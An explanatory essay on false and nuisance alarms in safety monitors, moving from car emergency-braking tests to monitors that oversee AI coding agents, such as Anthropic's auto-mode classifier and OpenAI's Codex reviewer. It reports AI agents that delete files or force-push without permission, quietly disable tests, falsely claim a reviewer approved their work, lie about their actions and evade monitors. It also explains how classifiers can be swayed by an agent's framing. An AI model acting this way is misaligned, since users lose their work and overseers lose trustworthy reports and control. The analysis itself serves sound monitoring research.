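A steel plate in the road can return a strong radar echo, but it isn't an obstacle, so braking for it is a false activation. Braking for a car ahead that is turning off the road is closer to a nuisance activation. That car is real and the gap is shrinking, but the driver behind can see that it will be out of the way in time. A regulator can test for both kinds, but only by choosing scenarios for each, and a pass or fail doesn't show why the test car braked.

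Testers script every movement, so they know what everyone intends. On the road, the system lacks this information, but the UN rule lets drivers interrupt the braking with a clear action that indicates they are aware of the danger, such as pressing the accelerator hard or switching on the turn signal.

A car that never braked automatically would pass every must-not-brake test, so both regulations also include tests in which the car must brake. Under the US rule, the car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 100 km/h, with the driver also braking at the highest speeds. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, objected that cars would have to brake much earlier than drivers expect and that other vehicles would hit them from behind. The Alliance challenged the rule in court in January 2025. If the carmakers are right, the steel-plate and parked-car tests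 won't reveal the problem, because neither includes a real hazard that the driver is about to deal with.

A handful of scenarios also can't measure how often a car brakes needlessly. To show with 95% confidence that it does so less than once in 100,000 km, a tester would need about 300,000 km of ordinary driving without a needless activation. NHTSA described its two tests as a baseline that could not rule out other false activations. A manufacturer could pass by tuning the system to recognise steel plates, even if it still braked needlessly for bridges, signs or shadows.

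The UN rule already applies in the European Union, which has required emergency braking in all new cars since July 2024 and braking for pedestrians and cyclists since July 2026. NHTSA's rule, as issued, gives most manufacturers until September 2029 to comply, so no new car in the United States has to pass the steel-plate test yet.

### Limits for machine-learning detectors

None of these regimes has a separate limit for monitors that learn from data. A braking system that recognises cars with a neural network takes the same tests as one that follows fixed rules. This is sensible because a needless emergency stop is equally dangerous in both cases. But a scripted test is weaker evidence about a neural network. Engineers can read a fixed rule to see what it will do at 79 km/h or on a rustier plate, but they would have to test a network under those conditions to find out. Retraining can also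 change how a network behaves in situations that the old version handled well.

General rules for AI mostly require developers to report how well their systems perform. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state its accuracy and how the developer measured it, but sets no limit on false alarms. No major safety standard appears to set such a limit for machine-learning detectors as a class.

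The closest thing to a required limit on false alerts is a policy of London's Metropolitan Police, which aims for no more than one false alert per 1,000 faces that its facial recognition cameras scan. The Oxford Circus deployment of 2020 would have met that limit, although seven of its eight alerts were wrong. The force could also meet the limit by raising the similarity threshold and missing more of the people it is looking for. A limit on false alerts per face therefore needs to be combined with a minimum hit rate and a minimum precision.

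## Monitors of AI agents

Monitors of AI agents have one advantage over radar monitors because users usually type their instructions to agents, and the monitors can read them.

### From tool call to alert

An AI agent acts by writing tool calls, short pieces of text such as a command to delete a folder. The software around the agent carries out each call and gives the agent the result. The transcript of a run consists of these calls and results, the user's messages, and the agent's comments. Some monitors check each call before it runs and can block it. Others read the transcript and judge whether the run as a whole was safe.

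The AI company Anthropic built a check of the first kind into its programming agent, Claude Code, and named it auto mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the steps:

1. Calls that only read or search go ahead without a check, as do edits to files inside the user's project.
2. Almost every other call goes to a classifier, an AI model that receives the user's messages and the agent's calls.
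3. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to lean towards blocking.
4. If the quick answer is to block, the classifier reads the same text again and reasons about it before deciding.
5. If it still blocks the call, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and the user takes over.

The classifier has to evaluate what a call would do, even if the call looks harmless. For example, if an agent writes a deletion command into a file and then runs the file, the classifier evaluates the deletion command.

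In step 5 the agent is the responder. A needless block usually makes the agent try once more, so a company can tolerate far more needless blocks than if each one interrupted a person.

### One deleted folder

Suppose a monitor raises an alert about a folder of reports while an agent is working on a user's computer. The correct classification of the alert depends on what the user asked for, whether the folder is gone, and how the monitor labels it.

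| The user's request | What the agent did | Labelled "folder deleted" | Labelled "unauthorised deletion" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Free up some disk space" | Deleted the only copy of the reports | Genuine | Genuine |
| "Delete the reports folder" | Deleted it | Nuisance | False |
| "Delete last year's reports" | Deleted this year's | Genuine | Genuine |
| "Free up some disk space" | Listed the folder as one it could delete | False | False |
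| "Free up some disk space" | Tried to delete the folder, but the command failed | False | False |

In the last row, the folder still exists, so both labels are wrong, but the user would want to know about the attempt. An alert worded "tried to delete a folder" would be genuine. A monitor that reads calls but not their results, like auto mode's classifier, should report attempts.

Blocking a call prevents the outcome that would show whether the alert was correct, just as a controller's instruction does when it prevents a collision. Less information is lost with a blocked call, because the text of the command shows which folder it would have deleted, but nobody can observe whether the user would have minded.

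### Permission as the hidden intention

Whether an alert was needless depends on the operator's own plan when a pilot levels off or an employee makes a backup, but on the user's wishes when an AI agent acts. The agent can misjudge those wishes while trying to help, which Anthropic calls overeager behaviour.

Users' instructions to agents are often ambiguous. At one company, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work on a program. The agent issued a command to delete branches from the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. The company therefore instructs its classifier to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. This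 produces a nuisance alert when the user did want the branches deleted from the server.

Anthropic deliberately accepts nuisance alerts for some actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to send them there has to run the command by hand or leave auto mode.

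Permission is harder to trace when one agent gives part of a task to another. The second agent receives the first one's instruction as if it were a message from the user, so everything in it seems authorised. Auto mode therefore also checks the instruction at the handover, when it can still compare it with the user's own words.

Even a monitor that watches behaviour closely can mistake a harmless program for an AI agent. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) evaluates a detector for AI agents that employees run without their company's approval. In the evaluation, an agent and a harmless program ran the same script with the same pattern of connections, and only the remote service differed. A rule based on behaviour would have to flag both or neither. The detector told them apart by checking whether the connection went to the address of an AI service.

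*Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) tested a monitor called AgentWatcher on 24 authorised actions and 24 matching unauthorised ones, in cases where the agent had also read text from an outside source. When that text agreed with the user's request, the monitor flagged 4 of the authorised actions and 21 of the unauthorised ones. When the text conflicted with the request, it flagged all 48 actions, authorised or not. In a separate test, switching the monitor on cut the success rate of attacks from 16% to zero, but the agent's score for useful work fell from 60% to 28%.

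### Approval prompts

To find out what users wanted, Claude Code originally asked for their approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's first account of auto mode, and 97% according to Anthropic in August 2026. But they rejected 39% of the agent's proposed plans, so they are willing to refuse when something seems worth reading.

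If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a careful user will approve 97 of them, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore tested attention directly. A research firm hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
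| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode caught 89%. Testers refused about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. That decline is consistent with alarm fatigue, though the people who reached 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start.

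The testers' own files weren't at risk, so developers protecting their own work might do better. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result and doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused. Even so, a hit rate of 13.6% is so low that a click on "approve" is weak evidence of what a user wants.

### Figures from live use

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a similar monitor for its programming agent, Codex. The agent works in a sandbox, an area of the computer where it can do limited damage, and a second AI model reviews its requests to act outside. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company:

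| | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox | 9,280 |
| Went to the reviewing model | 720 |
| Approved | 713 |
| Denied, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

With manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone. But the snapshot doesn't show how many of the seven denials were needless, so precision could be anything from zero to 100%.

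To measure needless denials, Trębacz and colleagues ran the reviewer on real requests that users had approved, and it approved 99.1% of them. If OpenAI's staff approve requests as readily as Anthropic's testers did, some of the other 0.9% were correct denials, and some of the 99.1% were dangerous requests that both the user and the reviewer approved. They measured the reviewer's hit rate, which was 90.3% for overeager actions, on synthetic cases because real traffic contains too few actions that should be denied.

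Anthropic tested an early version of auto mode on 10,000 real calls by employees' agents and on 52 real overeager actions. The last column below assumes that one call in 1,000 is overeager.

| | Harmless calls blocked | Overeager actions missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.1% |
| Quick answer, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 17% |

The second reading removes most of the needless blocks but adds misses. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The cases also come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the sample leaves out any that nobody noticed.

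In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something as permission. For example, one user said "Clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed changes to a program. The classifier treated this as consent to a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the work.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. An AI model graded each session on how much harm the agent did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. The second grade ensures that deleting a database on the user's orders, for example, is not counted against the agent. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so part of the difference may reflect differences in the users and their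 work.

### Many checks in one run

Auto mode blocks at least one action in about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier does real work, but needless blocks alone could produce the same figure. If each harmless call has a 0.4% chance of a needless block, the chance of at least one in *n* calls is

$$1 - (1 - 0.004)^n$$

The chance of at least one needless block in a session is 10% after 26 calls, 33% after 100 and 87% after 500. These figures assume that the classifier's mistakes are independent. In practice, an agent may repeat a call that the classifier wrongly blocks, which concentrates the needless blocks in fewer sessions.

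Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, therefore define false-alarm risk over a whole sequence. Their monitor follows the output of a language model (an AI model that writes text) as it appears. A separate checking model gives each step a safety score, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time a score falls below a threshold *λ*. The risk is

$$R(\lambda) = P(\text{some score falls below } \lambda \mid \text{the whole output is safe})$$

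Every extra step is another chance for a low score, so longer outputs carry more risk at the same threshold. To keep the risk below a chosen limit *ε*, a developer can set the threshold like this:

1. Collect *n* outputs that are known to be safe, and note the lowest score in each.
2. For each possible threshold, count the outputs whose lowest score is below it. Call this number *k*.
3. Choose the highest threshold for which (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) is no more than *ε*.

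To allow for small samples, the test adds one to both the number of safe outputs flagged and the total number of safe outputs before calculating the rate. With 199 safe outputs and a limit of 5%, a threshold may flag at most nine of them, because (9 + 1)/(199 + 1) is 5%. With fewer than 19 safe outputs, even a threshold that flags none of them fails the test.

This keeps the risk within the limit on average, but an unlucky set of safe outputs can still make the threshold too high. A stricter version keeps the risk within the limit with 95% confidence, and would allow only three of the 199. Both versions assume that later outputs resemble the sample. A developer who sets the threshold on runs of 20 steps and then monitors runs of 200 has no such assurance.

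Schirmer and colleagues tested the method on mathematical solutions and harmful conversations, not on agents that use tools. Its performance depended heavily on the quality of the score. With a false-alarm limit of about 30%, using a separate checking model caught more than 90% of one model's wrong solutions, while using the probabilities that model had assigned to its own words caught about half.

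Precision can still be low when the false positive rate is limited. If one run in 1,000 is unsafe and the monitor flags 5% of the safe ones, precision is at most 2%.

### Fifty cases of each kind

Some decisions deserve a user's attention without being harmful. An agent may have a good reason to change how it measures success, for example, but the user may want to confirm the change. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested whether AI models can pick out such decisions in three benchmarks about software:

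- In SpecGAP, the program does something important that the written requirements leave open.
- In SilentSwap, the program departs from the written requirements but still passes its tests.
- FeedbackTrace uses real conversations between programmers and agents, and cuts them off just before the user objects to something the agent decided.

In FeedbackTrace, the user's later objection supplies the missing information about what they intended, which only they know. But users object only to what they notice, so the benchmark can't include decisions they overlooked.

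For each benchmark, the researchers took 50 cases that warranted disclosure to the user and 50 that did not. Three AI models made a yes-or-no decision on each case, once from the original material and once with the help of a graph. For conversations, ordinary software builds the graph by grouping each request with the actions and replies that followed, so that the monitor can compare what the user wanted with what the agent did. These are the hit rates and false-alarm rates with the graph:

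| Model | SpecGAP | SilentSwap | FeedbackTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 76% and 22% | 86% and 58% | 94% and 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 84% and 20% | 88% and 22% | 58% and 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 80% and 16% | 76% and 12% | 54% and 16% |

The graph raised the hit rate in all nine comparisons and lowered the false-alarm rate in eight, though some of the changes were only one or two cases out of 50. Luna's 94% on FeedbackTrace is less impressive than it looks because the model flagged nearly everything.

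GLM-5.3's result on SilentSwap is one of the best in the table. It flagged 38 of the 50 cases that warranted disclosure and 6 of the others, a precision of 86%. If only one case in 1,000 warranted disclosure, the same two rates would give

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.76}{0.001 \times 0.76 + 0.999 \times 0.12} \approx 0.6\%$$

or one genuine alert in about 160. The true base rate may well be higher. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real sessions and found severe cases of evading monitors in around 2% of them, and of misrepresenting success in around 2%. At a base rate of 2%, precision would be 11%.

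Fifty harmless cases are also too few to show that a monitor is fit for detecting rare events. Even if GLM-5.3 had flagged none of them, its actual false-alarm rate could have been as high as 6%. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, its false-alarm rate would have to be below 0.08% for half of its alerts to be genuine. Showing that would take almost 4,000 harmless cases with no false alarms.

### 100% precision and 11.3% of failures

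A test set with too many bad cases can overstate a monitor's performance even more. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that ignores the user's request and uses only the pattern of an agent's steps. They reduced each step to a type, such as "search" or "edit", and mapped which types follow which. The map for SWE-agent, a programming agent, has 25 states. The monitor replays a run on the map and raises an alert if the agent's cycle rate is too high, which happens when the agent keeps returning to the same types of step.

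At the strictest threshold, precision was 100% and the monitor caught 11.3% of failures. But 84.3% of the runs failed, so a monitor that flagged every run would already have a precision of 84.3%. The share of successful runs that the monitor flagged follows from the reported figures:

| Cycle rate above | Hit rate | Precision | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.750 | 85.2% | 86.4% | 72% |
| 0.842 | 65.3% | 90.5% | 37% |
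| 0.917 | 38.9% | 95.6% | 10% |
| 0.957 | 11.3% | 100% | 0% |

Cho and colleagues recommend the first setting for alerting a human and the last for stopping the agent automatically. At the first setting, the monitor's precision was 86.4%, but it flagged almost three-quarters of the runs that were going to succeed.

At its strictest setting, the monitor does better than chance. It raised about 38 alerts in a test set of roughly 400 runs, all on runs that failed, and there is less than a 1% chance that 38 runs picked at random would all be failures. However, only about 63 of the test runs succeeded, so even with no false alarms among them, the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 5%. If the agent improved until only 5% of its runs failed, precision could be as low as 11%.

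A failed run also differs from a harmful one. An agent that goes round in circles wastes time, but an agent that works efficiently may still delete the wrong folder.

### Learning to find needless alarms

In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 510 alarms from three agent-safety monitors in four combinations of monitor and benchmark. Of these alarms, 239 were about runs that the benchmarks label as safe. The share ranged from 39.4% to 57.9% depending on the combination.

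Cho and colleagues note that one of the benchmarks, ATBench, has a balance of safe and unsafe runs. About half of the alarms raised at random on it would therefore be needless. That share would be far higher where unsafe runs are rare.

The monitors' risk scores did not help separate needless alarms from the others. Of the 27 alarms with the lowest scores, about 5% of the total, 12 were needless, compared with about 13 expected in a random 27.

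Yan and colleagues wanted a better order without asking anyone to label alarms first. For each combination they had 40 runs that were verified as safe and had raised no alarm, and they trained a program to look for alarms that resemble safe runs. The difficulty is that the monitor has already sorted the safe runs. The 40 examples are ones that it accepted, and the needless alarms are the ones that it didn't. A program that simply learned to tell the 40 examples from the alarms would copy the monitor's mistakes. The method has four steps:

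1. The program represents each run by numbers taken from inside the monitor. It shifts the 40 safe examples towards the boundary between accepted and flagged runs, so that they look more like safe runs that set off an alarm.
2. It learns to score the shifted examples above the alarms, but with a smaller penalty if an alarm that looks plausibly safe also gets a high score.
3. It repeats the training to get three versions, takes the median rank of each alarm, and trains a single final version to reproduce that order.
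4. It adjusts the order by comparing the alarms with one another and with groups of similar safe runs.

The first 27 alarms in the new order included an average of 22.7 needless ones, compared with 17 for the best existing method and 18 for an AI model that judged each run afresh. In a larger test with 4,054 alarms, the first 5% included 94 needless ones, compared with 66 for the best existing method.

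That 5% was about 203 alarms, so more than half of those at the top of the list were genuine. A company that dismissed them unread would miss real warnings. Yan and colleagues keep every alarm active and change only the order in which people review them. Someone looking for unsafe runs should start at the bottom of the list. The top is more useful to an engineer who needs examples of needless alarms to repair the monitor.

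### Agents' stated reasons

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act and describe afterwards what they did. These accounts may not reliably show what the agent intended, though it is easy to read them that way because a radar track comes with no explanation at all.

An agent's comments and the results of its calls contain facts that its actions lack. Auto mode's classifier reads neither, so if the user never mentioned "job abc123", it can't tell whether the agent looked the name up or invented it. Reasoning can also reveal a harmful aim behind actions that look innocent, which is why Anthropic considers monitors of reasoning and monitors of actions complementary. In the 8,600 sessions, some agents reasoned that they shouldn't disable tests and then quietly disabled them.

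Other agents in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. *The Agent Knew* (2026) reports experiments in which agents had complete and true information and still lied about what they had done. According to the paper, monitors that read an agent's reasoning are "useful but fragile".

Anthropic hides the agent's comments from the classifier so that the agent can't talk it into approving something, for instance by arguing that the user had implicitly agreed. The company tested the alternatives:

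| What the classifier reads | Result |
|---|---|
| User's messages and agent's calls | The version that Anthropic chose |
| The same, plus the agent's comments and the results of its calls | Worse on overeager actions |
| Agent's calls only | Fewest misses, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for |

The second row is evidence against trusting stated reasons, but it doesn't isolate their effect, because Anthropic added the comments and the results together. Anthropic suspects that a longer transcript is both harder to read and more open to the agent's framing.

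An agent can give an honest reason for an action without settling whether the alert was genuine. An agent that deletes reports "to free up space, as the user asked" may be telling the truth about its aim, but the alert is still genuine if the user wanted to keep the reports.

The reasons an agent gives for its actions are better grounds for raising an alert than for cancelling one. If agents give an innocent explanation for 95% of authorised deletions and 85% of unauthorised ones, such an explanation lowers the odds that a deletion was unauthorised by only about a tenth. If agents admit to overstepping in 5% of unauthorised deletions and 0.05% of authorised ones, an admission multiplies those odds by 100.

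A claim of permission is more useful than a claim about motives, because a monitor can check it. If an agent writes that the user approved a deletion, the approval should appear in the user's messages, and its absence is a good reason for an alert.

*The Agent Knew* uses measurements of the model's internal activity, rather than the agent's words, to forecast an unauthorised action before the agent takes it. A threshold fixes the false-alarm rate on harmless actions. The measurements are harder for an agent to manipulate than an explanation, although the paper cites work in which models evaded them. Because they come from the agent, they can't reveal a wish that the user never expressed.
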